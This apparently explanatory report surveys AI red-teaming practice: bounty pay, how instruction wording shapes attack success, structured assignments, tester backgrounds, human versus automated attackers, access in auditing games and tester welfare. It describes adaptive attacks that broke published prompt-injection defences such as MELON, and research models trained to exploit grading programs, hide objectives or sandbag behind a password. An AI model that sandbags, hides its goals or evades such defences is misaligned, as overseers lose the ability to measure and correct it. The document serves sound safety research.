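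OpenAI's public bounty still excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as getting a model to use rude language or to repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine. This sensibly avoids thousands of trivial reports, but a tester who finds a jailbreak for a more serious subject has to hope that a private campaign is open or that OpenAI will make an exception. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and someone can say what to fix.

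### Evidence on whether pay makes a difference

None of these contests and bounties varied the pay while keeping everything else the same. Everyone in a Gray Swan contest competed under the same scoring rules, and the contests differed from one another in tasks, models and length as well as in prize money. GitHub changed its payments, its limit on submissions and its invitation scheme at the same time. OpenAI raised its base payments in the same month that it introduced several bonuses. Anthropic's public contest on its classifiers began without prizes, and the company added them two days later, but by then participants had also had time to learn.

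Sridhar and Ng's *Hacking for Good* (2021) used HackerOne records to estimate how the number of valid reports changes with the size of a software bounty. It found an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2, so doubling the bounty would bring only about 7 to 15 percent more valid reports. If the same held for OpenAI, quadrupling its payments would bring 15 to 32 percent more.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened after Google raised some of its payments in July 2024, by up to 200 percent for the most serious flaws. Google then received more high-value reports, partly because experienced researchers shifted their efforts to finding these flaws and partly because new researchers joined. The two findings are compatible, since higher pay may do little to increase the total number of reports but still direct good testers to the flaws a sponsor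 cares about most. Neither study assigned payments at random, and both concern software, where people mostly agree on what a flaw is.

For AI models, a sponsor could run the experiment inside an ordinary contest. Because a tenth of the participants may do almost nine-tenths of the work, the sponsor should first pair testers with similar records, then randomly assign one from each pair to each of two groups. Both groups would have the same models, tasks, time and total prize money. One group would earn a flat amount per success, and the other would earn most of its money from the first success with each method. Judges who didn't know which group an attack came from would then count the distinct failures. With 200 testers and an average payment of $500, the prizes would cost $100,000, a third of the pool in Gray Swan's October contest.

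## What testers are told to look for

The instructions testers receive before they start steer them towards some failures and away from others, as payment does, but instructions cost a sponsor much less to change. Anthropic let its early crowdworkers choose how to make the assistant misbehave, whereas Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest required participants to produce one specified failure at a time.

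### Open and narrow instructions

Open instructions, which let testers try anything, suit a sponsor that can't predict what will go wrong. If a bank asks its testers to look only for leaked account balances, nobody will check whether the assistant tells a widow to keep using her late husband's card. A tester with open instructions might quickly come across that problem by chance.

People left to themselves tend to try the same things. Suppose ten testers each choose one of ten areas of risk, with a 64 percent chance of choosing the easiest area and a 4 percent chance of choosing each of the other nine. The chance that at least one tester chooses a given harder area is then only 34 percent (1 − 0.96¹⁰), so on average the group covers about four of the ten areas. If the bank assigns one area to each tester, it covers all ten, but it still misses anything it left off the list.

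Narrow instructions also encourage persistence. A tester with an open brief will probably switch to something easier after three hours without success, but one assigned only to get the assistant to move money without permission has to keep trying, and may find a failure that takes 30 hours to reach.

Testers given an open brief also decide for themselves what counts as success. The interview study *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) reports that professional red teamers look for "failure modes", while hobbyists often just want the model to obey them. A hobbyist might therefore stop at a result that a professional wouldn't bother to report.

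Feffer and colleagues saw the same trade-off in the six early exercises they compared. Open instructions avoid steering testers towards the sponsor's priorities, but they can also produce findings that have little to do with real use. None of the six combined a large crowd, open instructions and plenty of time. Short deadlines also push testers towards harms that are easy to find, so they may cause some of the problems attributed to open instructions.

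### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

In November 2026 Feffer and eight co-authors published *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, which directly tests how much the wording matters. It begins with a review of 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on programs. Four of the thirteen dimensions it identifies concern the text of the instructions: how specific the harm is, how long the instructions are, whether they include examples, and whether they define what counts as harmful. Six concern the task: the expertise testers need, the system they attack, what they may do, whether they also judge the replies, how the organiser measures success, and the form in which testers report. The other three are limits on time and attempts, whether testers work at the same time, and what they get for taking part.

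Some testers received a single line of instructions and others more than 500 words, and the time they had ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. Sponsors often give human testers a list of things they mustn't do. When the tester is a program, sponsors often give it a role to play and state that no ethical limits apply to it, because its safety training might otherwise make it refuse.

For the experiment, the researchers took real instructions from five exercises, which they attribute to Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set of instructions for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail. For autonomy, the least detailed version named only the broad category. The middle version named the misuse of intellectual property, and the most detailed added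 the example of copying a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*.

This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, read each set and wrote 100 attacks, which an established method called PAIR refined by trying an attack, examining the reply and rewriting it. The researchers did this against five models whose weights anyone can download. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave valid results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The success rates, in percent, were:

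| Instructions | All harms | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least specific | 18.3 | 19.2 | 14.6 | 20.7 |
| Middle level | 16.1 | 18.9 | 13.1 | 16.0 |
| Most specific | 17.3 | 15.3 | 12.5 | 22.7 |
| Short | 18.0 | 16.9 | 10.9 | 24.3 |
| Medium length | 14.9 | 15.9 | 13.3 | 15.1 |
| Long | 19.2 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 23.2 |
| With examples | 21.7 | 25.3 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Without examples | 14.4 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 |
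| With definitions of harm | 15.1 | 15.8 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7 | 19.2 | 13.3 | 22.6 |

Overall, the middle level of detail did worst, as did medium length. Examples were associated with more successful attacks and definitions with fewer. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition sets a boundary and may trigger a refusal.

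But the averages combine quite different patterns for the three harms. For autonomy and physical harm, attacks became less successful with each step towards more detail. Success dipped in the middle only for psychological harm, but by enough to make the average dip there too. For physical harm, success rose steadily with length, and definitions made almost no difference. Instructions based on the averages would therefore be poorly suited to at least one of the three harms.

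The reasons probably differ too. GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, produced harmful replies to 13.9 percent of attacks based on the broad physical-harm instructions. The rate fell to 5.3 percent when the instructions named a particular poison, presumably because developers train models to refuse such requests. With *Snow Crash*, a small model may fail because it can't reproduce the book.

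### How large the effects are

Several features of the instructions changed together, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate their effects. It estimates how much each feature shifts the odds of success (successes divided by failures), while accounting for differences in typical success rate between target models, kinds of harm and templates. All four features in the table had statistically significant effects. Long instructions had a higher raw success rate than short ones, but short ones had higher odds of success after the adjustment.

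In the statistical model, changing the kind of harm typically shifts the odds that an attack succeeds by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model shifts them by about 1.31. If an attack succeeds 17 percent of the time, an upward shift would raise its success rate to about 20 percent for a different kind of harm, or about 21 percent for a different target model.

The researchers conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. This is true of the five targets, but most of them are small models. When they added an unnamed frontier model, one of the most advanced systems, the factor for changing the target rose to about 5.7. They also calculated that the four features of the instructions, together with differences between harms, templates and targets, explained only about 10 percent of the variation in results.

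### What the experiment means for human teams

The researchers chose the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, so those comparisons are experimental, but the examples and definitions came with the templates. Only the templates from Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had examples, and only those from Meta and the Institute had definitions. Estimating the effect of examples therefore means comparing two templates with three others that also differ from them in tone, purpose and rules. Even if examples had no effect, the two templates with examples would have a one in ten chance of being the two most successful. Running more than 20,000 attempts doesn't solve this, because there are still only five templates.

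In a replication with a stronger attacker, neither examples nor definitions had a significant effect when the statistical model allowed each template its own typical success rate. The researchers removed that allowance because it overlapped with the two features, and both effects became significant. But removing it assumes that the templates don't differ in other ways that matter. Length wasn't randomly assigned either, and it had no significant effect when the frontier model was the only target.

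Using a single judge also adds uncertainty, because any bias in its scoring affects every figure. The judge may also be more likely to mark a vague task as done. One attack based on the broad physical-harm instructions was a request for a story about friends who destroy public property, while some based on the specific instructions were questions about chemical weapons. Successes at either count equally, though a sponsor would care far more about the chemical weapons attacks.

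The simulated tester also made mistakes that people would be unlikely to make. Some of its first attempts weren't attacks. Given instructions about intellectual property, it asked for a coffee-shop logo and for the first page of the US Constitution, which is in the public domain. Instructions that keep such a program on topic may do little for human testers, who get bored, look for easy money and ask the organiser what a rule means. The researchers say a simulation can't replace studies with human testers.

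The experiment also did not count distinct failures. The main argument for open instructions is that they lead testers to failures nobody expected, and an attack success rate doesn't measure that.

Human teams can still take a modest lesson from it. Wording that looks like a formality may change the results, so a sponsor shouldn't rely on a single version of the instructions. The sponsor could randomly give each tester one of two versions and compare the distinct failures each group finds. Psychologists had already reported in 1957 that telling people to "be creative" made their answers more creative, but later studies found that the effect depended on the task and the rest of the instructions.

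The results don't justify leaving out definitions of failure. Without them, testers may report many things that the sponsor doesn't regard as failures, and the people who judge the replies may disagree. A definition that rules out doubtful cases will lower the success rate, but it may serve the sponsor better.

### Structured assignments

A sponsor can also give each tester a different combination of things to try. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, describe how Google DeepMind did this with 225 testers in January 2024. A program wrote each assignment by filling in a template with up to five elements:

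- the rule the model should break
- how aggressively to attack
- the kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information
- a topic, which the tester chose before starting
- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the group of people to target

The testers produced 8,360 conversations. DeepMind paid them for their time, so they had no reason to rush.

Because the program combined the elements at random, the researchers could work out which ones mattered. Neither race nor gender alone significantly affected how often the model produced hateful or stereotyped replies, but some combinations did. For example, the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. An open exercise probably wouldn't produce enough comparable conversations to reveal this.

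Each extra element can add a lot of work, though. If the bank wants to compare four kinds of customer, five kinds of request and three languages, it has 60 combinations to test, or 1,200 attempts at 20 each. It needs far fewer attempts if it only wants to know how the assistant does in each language and has no reason to think that language matters more for some customers or requests than for others.

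Weidinger and colleagues compared their DeepMind exercise with two that had more open instructions, Anthropic's early exercise and the 2023 DEF CON event. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each and sorted them by meaning into 20 groups. The structured assignments didn't spread testers more widely. The three largest groups held 56 percent of DeepMind's conversations, compared with 52 percent of Anthropic's and 43 percent of DEF CON's. But DeepMind's testers concentrated on gender, race and medicine, as instructed, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers had drifted towards crime and sexual stories.

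This comparison used existing collections from different models and testers, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the instructions. It does suggest that sponsors can use assignments to direct testers' attention, possibly to the wrong places.

The researchers also sorted conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. Thirty percent of these were about advice and recommendations, compared with 1.3 percent of the conversations in DeepMind's exercise and about half a percent in each of the other two. Some users were probably complaining about answers that were useless rather than harmful. Even so, neither kind of instruction had led testers to concentrate on the subject where users most often had trouble. A sponsor with a product already in use could base some assignments on user complaints.

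DeepMind used only five elements because testers can keep only so much in mind. Weidinger and colleagues also thought detailed assignments might hinder specialists, who could treat them as a starting point. KAIST's later exercise, which supplied one of the five templates for the 2026 experiment, used a similarly light structure. Participants looked for stereotypes about Korea's regional universities however they liked, and anyone who got stuck could consult a card of suggested strategies.

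### Testing from a list of keywords

The narrowest instructions are lists of forbidden words. Two people whom Ren and colleagues interviewed in China worked from such lists. One, an outside expert, tested whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand sensitive terms by writing prompts to elicit them. Government agencies and companies that monitor public opinion had compiled the list. The other worked at a social media company whose bot wrote comments under users' posts. Four people there divided the keywords among themselves and discussed only the words on their lists.

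Keyword lists have some advantages. A program can check thousands of replies in seconds, people rarely disagree about whether a word appeared, and the sponsor can repeat the test after every update. A list also gives the company something definite to show a regulator.

Chinese rules have encouraged this kind of testing. An earlier technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, required providers to assess the safety of their services and submit a report when they registered them. A national standard on the same subject, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. A compliance guide from Tech Jacks Solutions describes it as a recommended standard with 31 categories of risk, at least 10,000 keywords and at least 2,000 test questions. The minimum number of questions averages about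 65 per category, so a company could meet it without testing each risk thoroughly.

A list of words to search for can miss harm done in other words. If the bank searches replies for "balance" and "account number", it won't notice when the assistant tells a caller that the neighbours could easily afford a new car, but it will flag a harmless explanation of what a balance is. A model may also learn to avoid the listed words while conveying the same information, which would improve its test results without protecting customers any better.

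A keyword list won't catch failures that have no typical vocabulary, such as a fluent but mistaken explanation of fractions. A manager of an AI teaching system for schools told Ren and colleagues that the company also tested for misleading content, which staff called "not good" rather than harmful. Lists work best for checking that known failures haven't returned, as long as other testers are free to look beyond them.

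### When testers find little

Suppose two banks each announce that their red teams found no serious failures. The first gave its testers a list of 5,000 words and asked whether the assistant would repeat them. The second gave 40 people a month to find any way the assistant could harm a customer. The second result is much more reassuring, but customers and regulators can't know this unless the banks disclose what they told their testers to look for.

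*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* therefore recommends treating instructions as part of the method and publishing them with the results. If the exact text could help an attacker, the sponsor can describe the instructions using the thirteen dimensions instead. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues asked sponsors to name any significant risks they knew their testers hadn't examined. To meet that request, the first bank would have to add that nobody had checked whether its assistant gives customers harmful advice in ordinary language.

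## Who does the testing, and with what access

Two testers can read the same instructions and test different things. If a bank asks them to check an AI assistant for harmful financial advice, a security engineer will probably try to trick the assistant, while a debt counsellor will ask it the questions clients ask every week. Their access matters too, since a tester who can only chat with the assistant sees much less of it than one who has the source code.

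### Insiders, specialists and ordinary users

Employees know how the system works and whom to ask when they don't. But Gillespie and colleagues note that few employees have training in languages, history, law or ethics, and that their employers don't reward such knowledge. Early social media platforms similarly relied on their own engineers to decide which posts were harmful, and often underestimated the harm to women, racial minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities.

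Hiring outsiders doesn't fix this if they resemble the insiders. Most of the experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. They are good at getting past safeguards, but they may not recognise a dangerous answer on a subject they don't know. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) mentions apparently AI-written books on Amazon that told readers to identify wild mushrooms by smell or taste. Foraging experts consider this life-threatening, but a tester who knew nothing about mushrooms would have had no reason to report it.

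Ordinary users bring situations that neither kind of specialist thinks of. In a field study that Park and colleagues review, users tested image generators for several weeks and found subtle failures that others had overlooked. People who build AI systems thought the reports were useful enough to act on. This is evidence that users notice different failures, but not that they find more failures per hour than specialists do.

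Subject experts also need a say in what the team tests. Ren and colleagues review research that found developers often use such experts to collect data but leave them out of design decisions. A debt counsellor who joins only to mark the assistant's answers can't point out that the testers are asking the wrong questions.

### Background, language and disagreement

Google DeepMind's STAR exercise tested whether it matters who attacks and who judges. For each targeted demographic group, Weidinger and colleagues had members make half the attacks and other people make the rest. Two people then judged each conversation, and an arbitrator considered their disagreements. The researchers matched judges and arbitrators to the targeted group in the same way.

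They concluded that matching made the judgements more sensitive, meaning that members of a group noticed more harm to it. There is no independent measure of how hateful a reply is, so this doesn't show that the judgements were more accurate. But it does mean that a sponsor can lower its failure rate just by choosing different judges. Suppose ten people judge a reply about a minority, and only the two who belong to it see an insult. A majority vote would record no failure, whereas an arbitrator would at least have to read the two judges' reasons.

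*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a set of Chinese test questions that exposed weaknesses English-centred sets had missed. Translating English attacks would be cheaper than writing new ones, but a translator is unlikely to add a local scam or an insult that exists in only one region.

Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance in July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, arguing that no single internal team can supply all the languages, regional knowledge and expertise that testing requires. The company funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and is also assembling a network of specialists who can join its tests directly.

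The University of Washington's share was $25,000, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI alliance* (Pistorius, 2026). That wouldn't employ a researcher for a year, but it came without conditions, so Microsoft can't steer the work towards its own products and the laboratories don't have to test them at all. The specialist network will probably do more for Microsoft's own red team, although the announcement included no results from the network or the laboratories.

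### People and programs against the same defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against both human and automated attackers. The 14 researchers included several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

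One of the attackers was a search program that kept a pool of earlier attacks. At each step, a language model rewrote some of these, another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the program kept the best. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with cash prizes, who attempted indirect prompt injection against AI agents. The contest used ten models and five defences, and participants didn't know whether a defence was switched on.

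The program and the contest had 29 scenarios in common, each a particular task with a particular model and defence. Together, the contestants succeeded in all 29, while the program, with up to 800 queries for each, succeeded in 20 (69 percent). Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the program.

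Nasr and colleagues give several reasons for caution about this comparison. Contest participants range from experts to beginners, and some submit the same attempt repeatedly, so their average success rate is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do. Attempts also take different amounts of time. A program may make hundreds while a person is thinking about one, so it can need more attempts yet finish sooner. Participants also worked harder on some scenarios than on others, which a program doesn't do.

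The largest problem is that the crowd had many independent tries at each scenario, while the program had only one run, without restarting. If each run had a 69 percent chance of success in every scenario, the chance of at least one success in three runs would be 1 − 0.31³, or 97 percent. The true figure would be lower because some scenarios were surely harder than others, but the researchers expect more runs would have helped a good deal.

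The contest's figures show that a human success rate may reveal little about a defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 percent of submissions succeeded in a scenario without protection. When the organisers added a filter called PromptGuard to the same scenario, 23.8 percent succeeded. The filter is unlikely to have made the model so much easier to fool. More likely, different people attempted the two versions, or the same people had learned from the first.

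People were also useful for checking the programs. Another automated attacker learned by trial and error from a numerical score. While attacking one defence, it learned to raise the score by repeating a phrase many times. This showed nothing about the defence, since language models tend to repeat whatever they have just read. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't exploited the scoring in this way.

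### Automated attackers in 2026

Automated attackers have since improved relative to human ones. *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an attacker trained by self-play, practising against models that were learning to resist it. Its developers took scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' indirect prompt injection contest and had GPT-Red write new attacks to replace the human ones. GPT-Red succeeded substantially more often than the people had. It also outperformed GPT-5.5, a general model instructed to attack but not specially trained to do so.

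The developers warn in a footnote that this doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything. The human attacks came from the 2025 contest, and if the target models were different this time, the people who wrote those attacks had no chance to adapt to them. The developers also say that the real test is an attack on a working system whose model and design the attacker knows only in part. Still, the human attacks came from the kind of crowd that had beaten the search program a year earlier.

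Automated attacks have also become easy to run. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that takes a goal in ordinary language and writes the code for the attacks. It made 7,727 attempts on a Meta model in about three hours, and about 85 percent of its attacks succeeded. The system's builders reported these figures, and they chose a fairly easy target.

Stronger models resist attacks better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker with no human expert, and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it. The best method worked on 5.0 percent of harmful requests to Fable 5, 8.5 percent to Opus 4.8 and 8.8 percent to Fable 5.1. Although these rates are low, the campaign produced more than 3,200 harmful answers across the three models. Most successes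 came within one or two rewrites, so letting the attacker persist with the same request added little.

If a sponsor can describe a failure in advance and a program can check for it, an automated attacker is now the sensible place to start. The sponsor can run it for as long as needed and again after every update. But people still chose the 68 goals for those 7,727 attempts. A program set up to extract account balances won't detect that the bank's assistant is rude to people who write poor English. Automated attackers also tend to repeat a few tricks, as the experiments with PISmith and RL-Hammer showed, so their totals can exaggerate how widely they have searched.

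### People working with programs

Park and colleagues tested one way of combining human and AI red teaming. They asked 71 university students, most of them new to red teaming, to find failures in a shopping assistant. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI help, and about half had the help first. In the AI-assisted session, one program suggested attacks, another looked for failures in the assistant's replies, and a third drafted the reports.

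With help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 never succeeded. Each student also tried more kinds of attack, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. But the group had already tried every kind without help, so the programs spread known ideas to more students without adding any that were new to the group.

Some students seem to have learned from the suggestions. The attacks they wrote themselves succeeded 12.9 percent of the time when help was available and 4.4 percent when it wasn't. But six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, and one described starting to write prompts "that followed a similar style". A sponsor could limit this by showing people suggestions only after they run out of their own ideas.

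AI help with judging and reporting is more worrying. When the failure-finding program flagged a reply, students recorded the same type of failure 96 percent of the time. The drafting program wrote 160 reports, and students submitted 150 of them unchanged. One student admitted to not spending much time thinking about reports written with AI.

This also casts some doubt on the main result, because the students made the final decision about what counted as a success. They rated 43 percent of replies as high or critical in severity with the program's help, compared with 14 percent without it. Some of the extra successes may therefore reflect the program's assessment of the replies rather than better attacks. Park and colleagues acknowledge that judges who didn't know which replies came from assisted sessions could have separated the two effects. It would be wise to have testers record their own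 verdict before they see the program's.

Experienced testers seem to treat suggestions more freely. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people from industry a tool that let them describe an imaginary user, such as a yoga instructor or a political strategist, and have a model rewrite attacks from that user's point of view. The suggestions gave participants ideas they wouldn't have thought of, even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely. The study was small and had no comparison group working without the tool. Deng and colleagues also accept that an imaginary yoga instructor only approximates a real one, so the tool can't replace recruiting people with different backgrounds.

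One of four industry specialists whom Park and colleagues interviewed described how their work had changed: "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." They wanted to know when someone had last updated the attack program's methods and whether its suggestions had become repetitive. Checking the program is a new task for a red team, and it requires people who can still attack a system without help, because otherwise nobody would notice what the program had stopped finding.

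### What more access adds

Most outside testers can only send a model messages and read its replies. A developer can also let them examine the model's internal activity, search its training data or train it further. Researchers have studied how much this access helps by running auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

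In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. The model tried to give answers that would get high scores from the programs that grade models during training, including answers that exploited those programs' mistakes. Of the four teams that investigated, the three that could examine the model's internals and search its training data found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

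With just one team in the restricted group, the difference might have come from skill or luck. People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so later researchers have used AI investigators, which can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported a rerun of the same game in July 2025. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess.

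In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also used human investigators but had them look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test so that the developer underestimates what the model can do. The investigators received five models and had to work out which two did badly on some tests unless the input contained a password.

| Game | Investigator | Access | Result |
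|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Three human teams | Conversation, internals and training data | All three found the objective |
| Marks and colleagues | One human team | Conversation only | Did not find it |
| Anthropic | One AI agent | Conversation, internals and training data | Found it in 13% of runs |
| Anthropic | Many AI agents pooling their findings | The same | Found it in 42% of runs |
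| Taylor and colleagues | One human team, 160 person-hours | Conversation and internals | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same team, 80 more person-hours | The same, plus further training | Classified 2 of 5 correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One AI agent | Conversation only | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One AI agent | The same, plus a helper that wrote varied openings for the model to continue | Found it in 58.0% of runs |

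In the *AuditBench* experiments, more access did not always help the agent find more. Tools for reading a model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that worked from outside, though they helped with some models. For one model with a hidden bias against regulating AI, an internal tool raised the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight, but the helper that wrote varied openings raised it to 15. With the most secretive models, no tool improved the success rate by more than about two percentage points.

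Part of the problem was that the agents used their tools poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues let an agent write openings itself, without the helper, but in two-thirds of runs it never did. Other tools produced misleading clues, which the agent followed instead of asking questions that would have worked. A human tester given a large file of internal measurements and no training in reading them might well do the same.

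Access to training data looks more valuable. Anthropic found that searching it was key to winning its rerun, as were tools for examining the model's internals. *AuditBench* didn't offer its agents such a search, which may be one reason internal access appeared less useful there. But such games probably overstate the benefit of searching the data, because the researchers planted each flaw by adding material that a good search can find. When a flaw emerges from millions of ordinary documents, there is no planted material to find.

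Permission to train the model had a different advantage. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer made both sandbagging models perform at full strength. It also improved some of the honest models, so the investigators couldn't reliably use it to tell which models were sandbagging, and overall they did worse than expected from random guessing. But a sponsor that mainly wants to know how capable a model is can let outside testers train every model briefly and measure the result, without identifying which ones are sandbagging.

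### Whether familiarity narrows the search

Access also gives testers knowledge, and one researcher whom Ren and colleagues interviewed in China believed this could narrow what testers try. That is plausible, since the students who began to imitate the program's suggestions show how easily an early example can shape later attempts.

Evidence from Nasr and colleagues mostly supports giving testers full details of the defences they attack. They attacked several defences, including MELON, which runs an agent a second time with a harmless task to see whether it still takes the same actions. Their search program got past MELON 76 percent of the time with Llama 3.3 without knowing how the defence worked. When given the full details, the program soon found an attack that behaved differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95 percent. The researchers advise companies to tell human testers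 about every defence in the system. They also urge academics to try breaking their own defences by hand, since the inventor of a defence is often best placed to find its weaknesses.

Yet the inventors of most of those 12 defences had reported almost no successful attacks before other people, who had read about the designs, broke them. Knowledge of a defence therefore doesn't seem to be what limits insiders. The inventors may have tried less hard because they wanted the defence to work, or they may have followed their field's custom of testing against a fixed list of old attacks. The first explanation would be a reason to have someone else make the final assessment of a defence, while the second would only be a reason to give inventors better tests.

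A sponsor can get the benefits of testing both with and without inside knowledge by giving testers only what an outside attacker would know at first, and the documentation halfway through. The sponsor can then compare the distinct failures found in each half, although testers will find some of those in the second half because they have had more practice. The reverse order doesn't work, because testers can't forget a design they have read.

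### Appointed critics and sincere dissenters

Insiders who want a defence to work might look harder for flaws if someone had the job of disagreeing with them. Gillespie and colleagues mention an early example, the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood. A red team is also an appointed critic, so it matters whether people listen to someone who criticises only because it is their job.

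In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues had groups discuss a problem. Some groups included a member who sincerely disagreed with the majority, and others included a member whom the experimenters had openly asked to play devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions, even when the devil's advocate actually held the view in question. In a related experiment, reported in *Improving decision making by means of dissent* (2001), a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the position they already held.

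Appointed critics can still help. Schwenk's *Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making* (1990) pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. The two findings are consistent if an appointed critic is better than none but not as good as a sincere one.

When a tester gets a bank's assistant to reveal a stranger's balance, the transcript is convincing whatever the tester believes. Sincerity matters more when a transcript can't settle the question, such as whether a failure is serious or whether the product should exist in its present form. Engineers can dismiss a paid critic's objections on these questions as role-playing. So a sponsor should let testers spend some of their time on whatever actually worries them. It should also invite people who opposed the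 product from the start because, although they are tiresome in meetings, nobody will suspect them of pretending.

### The strain of the work

A good red teamer has to imagine what a harasser, a trafficker or a terrorist would ask for, and then read the answer. Gillespie and colleagues quote one who proposed the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Much of this work resembles that of content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts from social media. Some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress. Red teamers also produce such material themselves, which can cause moral injury, the distress of having acted against one's own values.

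Users of the tool that Deng and colleagues tested were more reluctant to push for extreme content when they wrote as "I" than when they described an imaginary person as "he" or "she". A sponsor could see writing in the third person as a way to get stronger attacks, or as a way to protect testers by giving them some distance from the role. It may be both, but nobody measured how the testers felt afterwards.

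The strain is greater for some testers than for others. Employees may have a therapist through their company, while volunteers and crowdworkers have only the support the organiser chooses to provide. Outsourced workers have weaker legal protection and less secure jobs, which makes it harder to refuse an assignment. According to research that Ren and colleagues review, AI ethics work inside companies often falls to women and members of under-represented groups, who get little credit for it and sometimes burn out.

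If members of a minority are the best judges of insults against it, a sponsor that uses demographic matching will ask them to spend their days reading such insults. STAR separated attackers from judges, which suggests a compromise that would reduce this burden. Other people could write most of the attacks, and members of the group could judge a sample of the replies, for extra pay and with the right to stop.

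The usual protections for testers are warnings, breaks, the right to opt out and a choice of topics. Gillespie and colleagues think that support from other testers may be among the most effective, judging by research on content moderators. Non-disclosure agreements that forbid testers to talk about their work can make this support hard to get. Offering therapy isn't enough if testers fear for their jobs or have no time to go. When nobody used the therapists on call at one event, the organisers concluded that the event had been safe, but people may have many other reasons for avoiding a therapist.

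Little of this advice has support from studies of red teamers, and the best evidence concerns content moderators. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) found that showing images in greyscale reduced the emotional impact on reviewers, while blurring them completely made the work difficult. Greyscale has no equivalent for text, which a tester has to read to judge.

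Rotation moves testers off the worst material after a set time, but whether it helps depends on how the damage builds up. Suppose a year's testing involves 1,000 hours of disturbing material. Five testers would each face 200 hours, and 20 testers would each face 50. If the damage becomes serious only after 100 hours, rotation among 20 people protects everyone. If the first few hours do most of the damage, it harms 20 people instead of five. A sponsor who doesn't know which is closer to the truth should at least let testers leave the rota early and, some months after they finish, ask them in confidence how they are.

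Automation can reduce how much people have to read. A program can write thousands of attacks and discard the plainly harmless replies, leaving only a small share for people to review. But that share will be the worst of the material, with no dull stretches to give them a break. Gillespie and colleagues also worry that once a company describes its testing as automated, it will spend less on looking after the people who still do it.

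## Recording failures, including minor ones

When testers leave a project, or a program discards the replies that look harmless, the sponsor keeps only what somebody recorded. Testers rarely need reminding to record a dramatic failure, but they are more likely to leave out a minor one, such as a bank's assistant giving the wrong date for a salary payment and then the right one when asked again.

### What one odd answer can show

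Language models choose their words partly at random, so the assistant may answer the same question correctly 99 times and wrongly once. The one wrong answer still matters, because if customers ask the question 200,000 times a day, an error rate of 1 percent means 2,000 wrong answers a day.

If a failure occurs in a share p of tries, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

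If a failure occurs in 1 percent of tries, a tester has a 50 percent chance of seeing it within 69 tries and a 95 percent chance within 299. With only 20 tries, the chance is 18 percent. Most testers who make a quick check will therefore miss the failure, and a tester who does see it has information the others lack.

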